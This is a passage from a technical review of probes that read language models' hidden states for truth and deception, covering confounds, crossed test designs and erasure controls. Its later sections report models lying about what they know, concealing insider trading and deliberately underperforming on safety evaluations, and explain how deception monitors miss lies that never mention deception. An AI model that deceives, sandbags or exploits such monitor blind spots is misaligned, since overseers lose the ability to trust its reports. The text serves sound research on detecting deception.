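$$w = d_c + (r - r')\,d_s$$

Suppose that the model endorses 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that $d_s$ is twice as long as $d_c$ and at right angles to it. Taking the length of $d_c$ as 1, a right answer that the model rejects differs in score from a wrong one that it endorses by

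$$w \cdot (d_c - d_s) = 1 - 0.6 \times 4 = -1.4$$

With these invented numbers, the wrong answer scores higher. The same probe would still do well on ordinary data, because most right answers there are also endorsed.

Lu then estimated a correctness direction by comparing right and wrong answers with the same self-judgement, and a self-judgement direction by comparing endorsed and rejected answers with the same correctness. On the conflicting cases, the self-judgement direction transferred between subjects every time, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction always scored below chance, at 0.167 to 0.441. This is good evidence that self-judgement transfers better, but it doesn't show that the states lack information about correctness. If the two directions are not at right angles, a large self-judgement component can dominate the scores of both.

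Because Lu selected confident conflicts, the results also can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts occur in normal use. But a monitor would be most useful in these cases. If a model answers "Chicago" and wouldn't change its answer, a probe of this kind would probably give that answer a good score.

### Answer mass

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that correctness probes mainly follow how probable the model finds an answer. A model can give one answer in many wordings, or at the end of many different lines of reasoning. The *answer mass* is their total probability:

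$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)=a} P(y \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y$ is a complete output. "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu" both add to the mass of the answer Honolulu. The researchers estimate this mass by drawing many samples or, for multiple-choice questions, by averaging the probability of each option's letter over different orders of the options.

The hypothesis is that a state at the end of an answer reflects that answer's mass relative to the alternatives, while a state before the answer reflects how concentrated the mass is. Concentration is measured by $\sum_a m_q(a)^2$, the chance that two sampled answers agree. Linear readouts at the end of unseen questions correctly order pairs of questions by concentration 63% to 78% of the time. This signal could explain part of the success of probes that predict correctness from the question alone, since a model's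 sampled answers tend to agree on questions it gets right.

Yu and colleagues trained two probes to separate mass from correctness. Each training pair had one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer always had the positive label. The right answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the first probe's training set, and much less in the second's. They then tested both probes on the same new questions about science, social bias and safety. The baseline ranked the options by the average log-probability of their words. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first probe chose the right answer more often than the baseline, and the second chose it less often. This is aliasing again, because "correct" and "less probable" have the same label on every pair in the second training set.

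The effect was smaller for GSM8K problems with written reasoning, where the probes chose a right answer 78.7% and 70.7% of the time. This smaller effect is only weak evidence that the second probe had also learned something about correctness. A probe that had learned only to prefer improbable answers might have been expected to do worse, since an average of about 102 of 128 samples in the second training set were wrong. But each probe chose from 128 samples per test problem, and on an easy problem nearly any choice is right.

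In the most striking test, the training data contained no right answers at all. The researchers took two wrong options for each question and trained the probe to pick the more probable one. It still found the right answer to most new four-option questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Average log-probability of the words | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
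|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

The probe works because the option to which these models assign the highest probability is usually right. High accuracy on new questions therefore doesn't prove that a probe has learned anything about truth. However, the baseline in the table is weak. The probes learned from the models' preferences among option letters, which may be more accurate than the probabilities of the options' words. A fairer comparison would be how often the model's most probable letter is right.

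Mass also affected steering. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between right and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B's states. The vector favoured whichever answer already had more mass, whether right or wrong. If the same pattern held for the Obama question, a vector meant to make the model more truthful would push a model that already preferred Chicago further towards that answer.

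Self-judgement and answer mass may be partly the same signal, since a model tends to endorse answers to which it assigns high probability. Lu's main results held after correcting for the probability of the response. But an answer's mass is the total probability of all responses that give that answer, not the probability of one response, so neither paper shows which target the probes follow.

### How far truth directions are shared

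If models had a single direction for truth, training on varied subjects should separate it from other properties that match the labels only in some subjects. The evidence seems contradictory. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect right answers on seven datasets, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between similar collections of factual questions but mostly failed between facts, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, compared with more than 0.7 for the probes trained on two sets of general trivia. When the researchers forced each probe to use few of the hidden state's 3,584 entries, most pairs had less than 15% of their entries in common.

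In a plot of the states, the tasks formed separate clusters, and the distinction between right and wrong answers was secondary. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did looking for the best combination of the six existing probes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got much better results with Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. It also failed when a prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that a true statement went against the request. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all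 of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all their datasets came close to the specialised ones, and both teams found that probes can fail on kinds of data they weren't trained on. People building a monitor may therefore have a direction that fits every known dataset but no way to find one that will fit the next. Such a direction might also be a sum of several specialised ones, since Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one on all the data.

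Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the teams measured similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all directions equally, including thousands in which the states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight them by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine can therefore make two probes look more different than they are in practice. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works on that data, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will work too.

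Training a base model to be a chat assistant also changes how well probes transfer. Probes trained on factual and similar statements detected the switch to the user's answer with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that passes its tests on one version of a model may therefore need retesting on the next.

### Truth that the answer ignores

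A probe that follows the truth may still read information that has no effect on the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every model, probes on the last position separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But several base models made little use of this information in their answers, and post-training largely corrected those answers.

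This differs from the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, where a better threshold removed most of the errors. Laubrock measured how well the answer scores ranked true statements above false ones, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The poor ranking shows the information was lost or misused somewhere between the state and the answer.

To locate the effect of post-training, Laubrock copied states between base and post-trained versions of four models. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement transferred with the states at the tokens after the statement, not with the statement's own states. In earlier layers the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one model. Post-training therefore mostly changed how later computation used the information, though in some models it also changed the information itself. Two of the four base models put only 18% and 25% of their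 probability on the words "True" and "False", which makes their answers a less reliable measure.

Steering experiments give further reasons to distinguish whether a probe detects truth from whether the model uses what the probe detects. In Jayabahu's game, adding the accurate probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma changed at most two of 1,000 false answers to true ones at the layers and strengths tested. Ying and colleagues found that specialised truth directions made Llama favour correct answers, while the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

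Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes again separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average, enough to reduce an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.61.

Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data of one base model. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on private chat messages, where they agreed with a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the original base model. Training on correct labels from a narrow set of texts had led to the same error in the model as in the probe.

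## Tests that separate subject from answer

To find out whether a readout follows the subject or the answer, a researcher can change one, keep the other fixed and see whether the score moves. Yes-or-no questions make this easy:

| Subject | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Was he born in Honolulu? | Was he born in Chicago? |
| Marie Curie | Was she born in Warsaw? | Was she born in Paris? |

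In a *crossed design*, every subject occurs with every answer. If the examples are arranged in a table with a row for each subject and a column for each answer, a readout of the correct answer should give the same score down each column and different scores along each row. A readout of the subject should do the reverse.

If the model answers all four questions correctly, the table can't separate the given answer from the correct one. To separate them, the researcher has to change the model's answer without changing the question. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this with a hint that attributes a wrong option to a board-certified physician. The paper trained probes to predict the correct option from Gemma-2-9B's states on prompts without hints. When the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes predicted the hinted option with high confidence. The paper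 concludes that the hint erased the correct answer from the state. But this could be aliasing again, because if Gemma answered most of the original questions correctly, the probes may have learned to predict Gemma's answer rather than the correct one.

The design treats the score of a question on topic $i$ with answer $j$ as a sum:

$$s = \mu + \tau_i + \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $\tau_i$ is the topic effect, $\alpha_j$ is the answer effect and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Comparing two questions on the same topic cancels the topic effect, and comparing two with the same answer cancels the answer effect. If the answer effect differs between topics, we need to add an interaction term to the sum.

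### A worked example

Suppose a readout is meant to detect the answer "yes". On topic A, its average score is 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.8 when it is no. On topic B, the averages are 0.3 and 0.2. The topic effect is 0.6, and the answer effect is only 0.1. Scores vary around these averages with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The two topics are equally common, but the answer is yes for 90% of the questions on topic A and 10% of those on topic B.

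AUROC compares every yes with every no. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split these pairs by the groups that their members come from:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{g,h}\omega_{gh}\,\text{AUROC}_{gh}$$

The weight $\omega_{gh}$ is the share of pairs with a yes from topic $g$ and a no from topic $h$. With normal noise, each $\text{AUROC}_{gh}$ is $\Phi\big(d/(0.2\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two average scores and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

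| Yes from | No from | Difference $d$ | AUROC of these pairs | Share of pairs | Share if answers are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 | 0.64 | 9% | 25% |
| A | B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 81% | 25% |
| B | A | −0.5 | 0.04 | 1% | 25% |
| B | B | 0.1 | 0.64 | 9% | 25% |
| **All pairs** | | | | **0.92** | **0.58** |

The pooled AUROC of 0.92 comes mostly from comparing a yes on topic A with a no on topic B. A score based only on the topic would reach 0.90.

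Balancing the answers lowers the AUROC to 0.58, below the 0.64 within either topic. Topic no longer helps predict the answer, but it still shifts the scores so much that a yes on topic B almost always scores below a no on topic A. The within-topic AUROC better measures how well the readout detects the answer.

### Pairing queries within a topic

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, applied this idea to 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. They wanted to flag risky queries before an AI assistant answers them, so their target was a grade of risk from 0 to 2 rather than an answer. Their probes read the output of text-embedding models, which turn a whole query into one vector $e(x)$. Each probe is an average difference:

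$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big[e(x_{\text{high}}) - e(x_{\text{low}})\big]$$

Both queries in a pair concern the same topic, so the topic's contribution cancels. When a high-risk query had no partner, the researchers usually subtracted the average of the low-risk queries in its topic cluster. They also put each cluster entirely into training, validation or testing.

The probes' agreement with two oncologists on 90 real queries was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The oncologists' agreement with each other was 0.78 and 0.96. In another test, raising a query's risk without changing its topic moved the medical score 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase did, and the psychological score 6.2 times as much. This is good evidence that both probes measure more than the topic.

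However, pairing removes only what the two queries share. Real high-risk queries were so rare that a language model wrote all the grade-2 training examples for the two urgency probes. Each difference therefore also includes any contrast between real and synthetic text. The results on real queries make this less worrying for medical urgency, but for psychological urgency the logs contained only two real queries at the highest grade, which denotes suicidal intent. Řeháček and colleagues also chose the best embedding model and instruction using the same 90 queries, which somewhat inflates the agreement figures.

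A third probe, for how sensitive a query's topic is, had no topic-matched pairs. For 82% of its high-grade queries, the researchers subtracted a single average over all grade-0 queries, which were administrative. Topic explained 81% of the variance in this probe's scores, compared with 12% for the medical urgency probe and 22% for the psychological urgency probe. They conclude that the probe had learned to separate clinical from administrative text. The lack of pairing is one possible reason, and another is that a grade of topic sensitivity depends on the topic by definition.

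### What other controls add

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on unseen topics | Memorised links between training topics and labels | Cues that all the topics share, or a broad property such as fame |
| A classifier that reads only the text | An explanation by the cues this classifier can find | Cues that a better text classifier would find |
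| Random labels | A probe flexible enough to fit any labels | Reliance on topic, unless the shuffling stays within topics |
| Erasing the topic from the state | Dependence on a linear trace of the topic | Nonlinear traces of the topic |
| Changing the state | A direction with no effect on the output | What the direction represents |

Testing on unseen topics doesn't stop a probe from learning the topic during training. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes that grade language learners' writing. Exams often set a particular topic for each level, so topic predicts the grade, and holding out a whole collection of texts only penalises a probe for relying on topic. A poor result could therefore mean that the states lack the information or that the probe learned the topic instead. A good pooled result can also mislead. If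 the worked example's topics A and B were both absent from training but kept their average scores, the AUROC would still be 0.92, so the comparison has to be made within each unseen topic.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) combines a crossed design with text-only baselines. Its probes predict three yes-or-no properties of a user's request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. Together, these properties define eight classes. In half of the training data, every scenario contains one request of each class, so the scenario can't reveal the class. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 94% of test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for three text-only classifiers. On requests with misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and to between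 36% and 39% for the classifiers. One such request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests looking up live data, but the requested number is already in the text.

The larger gap on misleading wording suggests that the probe relied less on surface cues, though its 34-point drop shows that it still relied on some. No text-only baseline can fully settle how much the probe relied on such cues, because the model computes its state from the text, and a capable enough text classifier could in principle predict anything the state contains.

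### Random labels

A probe might also succeed because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. In their *control task*, every word gets a randomly chosen tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's *selectivity*:

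| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. The equivalent test for questions about people gives each person one random label for all questions about them. A probe that learns these labels could also have learned the real ones person by person.

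Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, so the task is little like real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the states as well as the probe. This dependence matters little for separating subject from answer, because high control accuracy is still a sign that the probe can easily identify the subject.

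How the researcher shuffles the labels matters more. Řeháček and colleagues shuffled theirs across all queries, and all three probes then performed at chance. The topic-sensitivity probe passed this control as clearly as the others, even though its scores mostly followed the topic. Shuffling across the whole dataset breaks the link between topic and label along with every other link, so it can't show whether a probe relies on topic.

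*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a more informative shuffled-label control. Its probes predict success from hidden states at different positions, and success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something beyond position.

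The same control, applied to topics instead of positions, exposes the problem in the worked example. Shuffling the answers within each topic while keeping the scores unchanged still gives an AUROC of about 0.89. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds a control with random directions for directions built from average differences, because these have little flexibility for a control with random labels to detect.

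### Erasing the topic

If a probe relies on the topic, removing the topic from the state should hurt it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test what a model itself relies on. They took an existing method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions it used, and repeats this until no new probe can beat guessing the commonest label. They then checked how well the model, BERT, still predicted words:

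| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect both properties well, but only the removal of part of speech damaged the predictions. Random directions account for nearly half of that damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed information back as a separate input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words. For grammatical relations, the method had removed 738 directions, evidently including some that carried other information.

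Later methods remove less. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change, in squared distance, that leaves the state with zero covariance with the property. For two topics, this makes the average state the same for both, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the data used for the erasure. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that LEACE removes information in a more targeted way than the repeated procedure, which also makes random changes. Erasure can be quite selective. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth from Llama's states, new probes for that kind did no better than chance, but new probes for the other kinds did about as well as before.

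Erasing the topic can hide an answer signal when the topic predicts the answer. After erasure, every linear score must have the same average on both topics. In the worked example, topic A has 80 percentage points more yes answers than topic B. If the answer effect stays at 0.1, equal averages force A's scores to be 0.08 lower than B's for the same answer. A yes on topic A then scores only 0.02 above a no on topic B, and this combination makes up 81% of all yes-no pairs. The pooled AUROC falls to 0.55, although the same answer effect would give 0.64 with no topic effect. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe had detected almost nothing except the topic.

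He et al. prove the general result and measure the resulting loss in performance on chest X-rays, using embeddings from an image model. The label was a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. It also didn't fully hide the tube. A classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

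Their remedy is to measure the tube's effect only among images with the same diagnosis and remove only that effect. The probe's AUROC then fell only to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect. In the worked example, this means subtracting the true topic effect of 0.6 from A's scores, instead of the full difference of 0.68 between the topics' averages, which gives the correct AUROC of 0.64.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method that erases a property while keeping the state's covariance with the label. The paper tests it on how likely Llama 3 8B is to write "he" after the name of a profession. Erasing stereotypes with LEACE cut the effect of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress", from a factor of 19.0 to 7.7, while the new method cut it only to 13.4. But the paper also proves that the two methods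 lead to identical predictions once a researcher refits a linear classifier without regularisation. The new method therefore helps when the rest of the model stays frozen, but not when the researcher trains such a classifier on the erased states.

### Changing the state

Erasing the topic tests whether a probe depends on it. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers need to intervene on the model, as Rana does by moving activations between answer centroids. The crossed design applies here too, because moving along an answer direction should change the answer but not the subject.

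*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives a clear example of the necessary control. On 116 prompts that a model already completed truthfully, removing the direction of the true answer's token eliminated the true answer in 99 cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did so in only 3. The change was specific, since the model still built the right sentence and failed only at the name. The paper presents this as a check on the method rather than a discovery about the model. That seems right, because removing a word's direction should suppress the word whether or not it is the true answer.

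A negative result is harder to interpret, because the state may hold the same information along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the information is necessary.

### Reversed questions during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used yes-or-no questions to test a direction for truth in Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write questions on each topic and then rewrite them so that the opposite answer was true. After checking the questions by hand, they gave Gemma each one with "Yes" and again with "No", and read the state at the answer. Their measure is a *margin*:

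$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a_q^{+}) - \phi(q, a_q^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_q^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q$ and $a_q^{-}$ is the false one. The subject's effect is the same in both terms and cancels. Any effect of the word "Yes" cancels across the set, because "Yes" is the true answer to half of the questions. A positive margin means that the probe scores true answers higher than false ones.

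The probe cleanly separated true from false answers to new science questions when there was no earlier conversation. The researchers then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. This made the margin between true and false answers negative. The probe had evidently learned something closer to the answer the prompt called for than to the truth, so the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

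The new probe also reversed, but only on some subjects. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the model gradually endorses the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The probe still favoured true answers to general questions, but it now favoured false answers to questions about chakras. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the chakras conversation |
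|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

So even a probe trained to ignore one way of reversing the answers can still follow another. It may be tracking what is true for the role the model is playing. When the researchers had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

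A conversation about the model's own consciousness had a similar effect to the one about chakras, but the chakras result is more convincing because the answers treated as true in the consciousness test are open to dispute. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

Steering can also have opposite effects in different contexts. Steering Gemma along a separate direction, read just before the answer, made it more likely to answer "yes" to the chakras questions when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the conversation. The effect didn't reverse for the consciousness questions. A simple sum of a topic effect and an answer effect can't describe these cases, because the sign of the answer effect depends on both the subject and the conversation. A researcher has to vary the context as well, because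 a probe that passes a crossed test in short prompts may fail in long ones.

### When the cells can't be filled

"Where was Barack Obama born?" has only one correct answer, so a test can't vary the correct answer while keeping the question fixed. Asking about his wife or his party changes the answer but also changes the relation. Asking "Was he born in Chicago?" changes the task, because the model now checks a named city instead of recalling one. Yes/no questions that name different cities may also differ in plausibility, because Chicago is more strongly associated with Obama than a random city is.

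A researcher can still keep the answer fixed and vary the subject, for example by comparing Obama with other people born in Honolulu. If all of them get a similar score, the readout isn't simply identifying Obama. The researcher can also vary the model's answer by adding hints or sampling several answers to the same question, though sampling doesn't help with a probe that reads the model's state before the answer begins.

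Other combinations exist but are rare, because of the same link between topic and answer that makes the crossed design necessary. With 200 questions on topic B in the worked example, only 20 would have the answer yes. The within-topic AUROC of 0.64 would then have a standard error of about 0.07, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance. The same shortage limits He and colleagues' remedy. Only about 100 of their training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the tube's effect precisely in a state with 768 dimensions.

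## Deception monitors that respond to the topic

The crossed design also applies to monitors that look for deception. A model can deceive a user in a text that never mentions deception, and it can write honestly about liars. The table shows how a monitor that follows only the topic would handle each combination:

| | The model is deceiving | The model is not deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| **Text about deception** | It tells a suspicious investor that a scheme it knows to be fraudulent is sound. Flagged, correctly. | It translates a character's lie into Spanish. Flagged, wrongly. |
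| **Text about something else** | It denies having information that it is using. Passed, wrongly. | It explains how to bake bread. Passed, correctly. |

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give a real example of the lower-left case in *Did you lie?* They trained a model to believe that its user was female. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model chose feminine word forms. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender, although it wrote in its private reasoning that it knew. Neither the question nor the reply mentions deception. The lies about party membership that did not activate "deception" features in Gemma belong in the same cell.

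The topic monitor's AUROC therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test set. It would be 1 on a set containing only the upper-left and lower-right cases, and 0 on a set containing only the other two.

### Why honest mistakes fall outside the target

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from being wrong, hallucinating, and saying something false without meaning to mislead. Because intent is hard to establish, other teams try to detect a broader category, *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be false.

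Under either definition, a model that believes Obama was born in Chicago and answers "Chicago" is honest, so a perfect deception monitor should pass this answer and any other associated hallucination. If the model believes this but says "Honolulu" to mislead its user, its answer is true by accident, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts such a statement as a knowing falsehood.

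Even a perfect deception monitor does not measure accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are lies and 980 are sincere, and 294 of the sincere answers are wrong. The monitor would remove the 20 lies, but 30% of the answers it passed would still be wrong.

Deciding which answers are lies is harder than this example suggests, because it requires knowing what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the claim wasn't a lie. They also looked at a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, in which the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably writing fiction,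 since it described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze between lines of dialogue, but MASK would label the reply dishonest.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main one works. Each training example puts a simple fact, such as one about blue whales, into the model's reply. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and the probe learns to distinguish the two prompts. The training data exclude the last five tokens of each reply, so the blue whale example ends at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false.

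This design stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true. But the two prompts differ both in what they ask the model to do and in whether they mention deception. The labels correlate perfectly with both differences, which is another case of aliasing.

The probe nevertheless had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, which look quite unlike its training data. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered this figure to 73.2%. This error alone would not change the AUROCs.

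Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their probes can detect deception-related topics instead of deception, as Gupta and colleagues note. The two probes that Gupta and colleagues ran on honest material were the main one and a second one, trained on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. Both read the states of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Honest material | Share wrongly flagged |
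|---|---|
| Open sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor reciting a lie | 87–100% with either probe |
| Statements in the voice of a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the main probe |
| Statements in the voice of an alien, paraphrases of a lie, translations of a lie | Below 36% with either probe |

The probes flag sarcasm and recital so often that neither probe would be usable on such material. But topic alone can't explain the whole pattern. Recital, paraphrase and translation all require the model to reproduce somebody else's lie, yet the probes flagged recital far more often than the other two. The model plays the liar in the recital test but acts as a writing assistant or translator in the others, so role-play may matter more than subject matter. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the probes respond to role-play, to false statements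 or to text related to deception.

Some of these rates may also be too high. If Gupta and colleagues used the threshold from the released code, the correction that lowered the detection rate would reduce the false alarms as well.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the threshold by reporting AUROCs, and their tests separate several possible targets. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered factual questions as a normal assistant and again in the role of one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely.

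In this form, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers made a second version, the *shared-persona prefill*, which places the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe must distinguish the answers themselves.

They also built three datasets in which the true answer loses out on some other property that usually accompanies truth:

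- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves open whether the character will say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which obeys it.

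The table gives AUROCs for truth in Llama. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe follows the competing property almost perfectly.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
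| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions falls below chance once the prompt no longer reveals the label. The probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's state as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, falls even further. The DolusChat probe hardly changes, because its training data pair a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so it could not learn to use the prompt as a shortcut. Removing that confound from the training data didn't remove the others, though. The compliance test reverses the DolusChat probe more strongly than any other, and the probe ranks the wrong but well-formatted answer as more truthful 97% of the time.

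The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the false answer, which separates truth from both compliance and likelihood. Its perfect scores on those tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its AUROC on the character data, 0.900 or higher in all three models, is more informative because its training data included no such characters, though the true answer goes against the prompt there too.

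These three confounds don't explain every failure. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Researchers also disagree about whether a false statement made in role-play is a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say, even when the user has asked for a character, because false content can harm a user whatever made the model produce it. Under this rule, a false claim made while playing a medieval physician is a lie, whereas Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false claim as honest in their stress tests. No monitor can satisfy both rules, and some apparent failures on the character data would count as successes for a monitor meant to detect intent.

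### Matching a probe to a kind of deception

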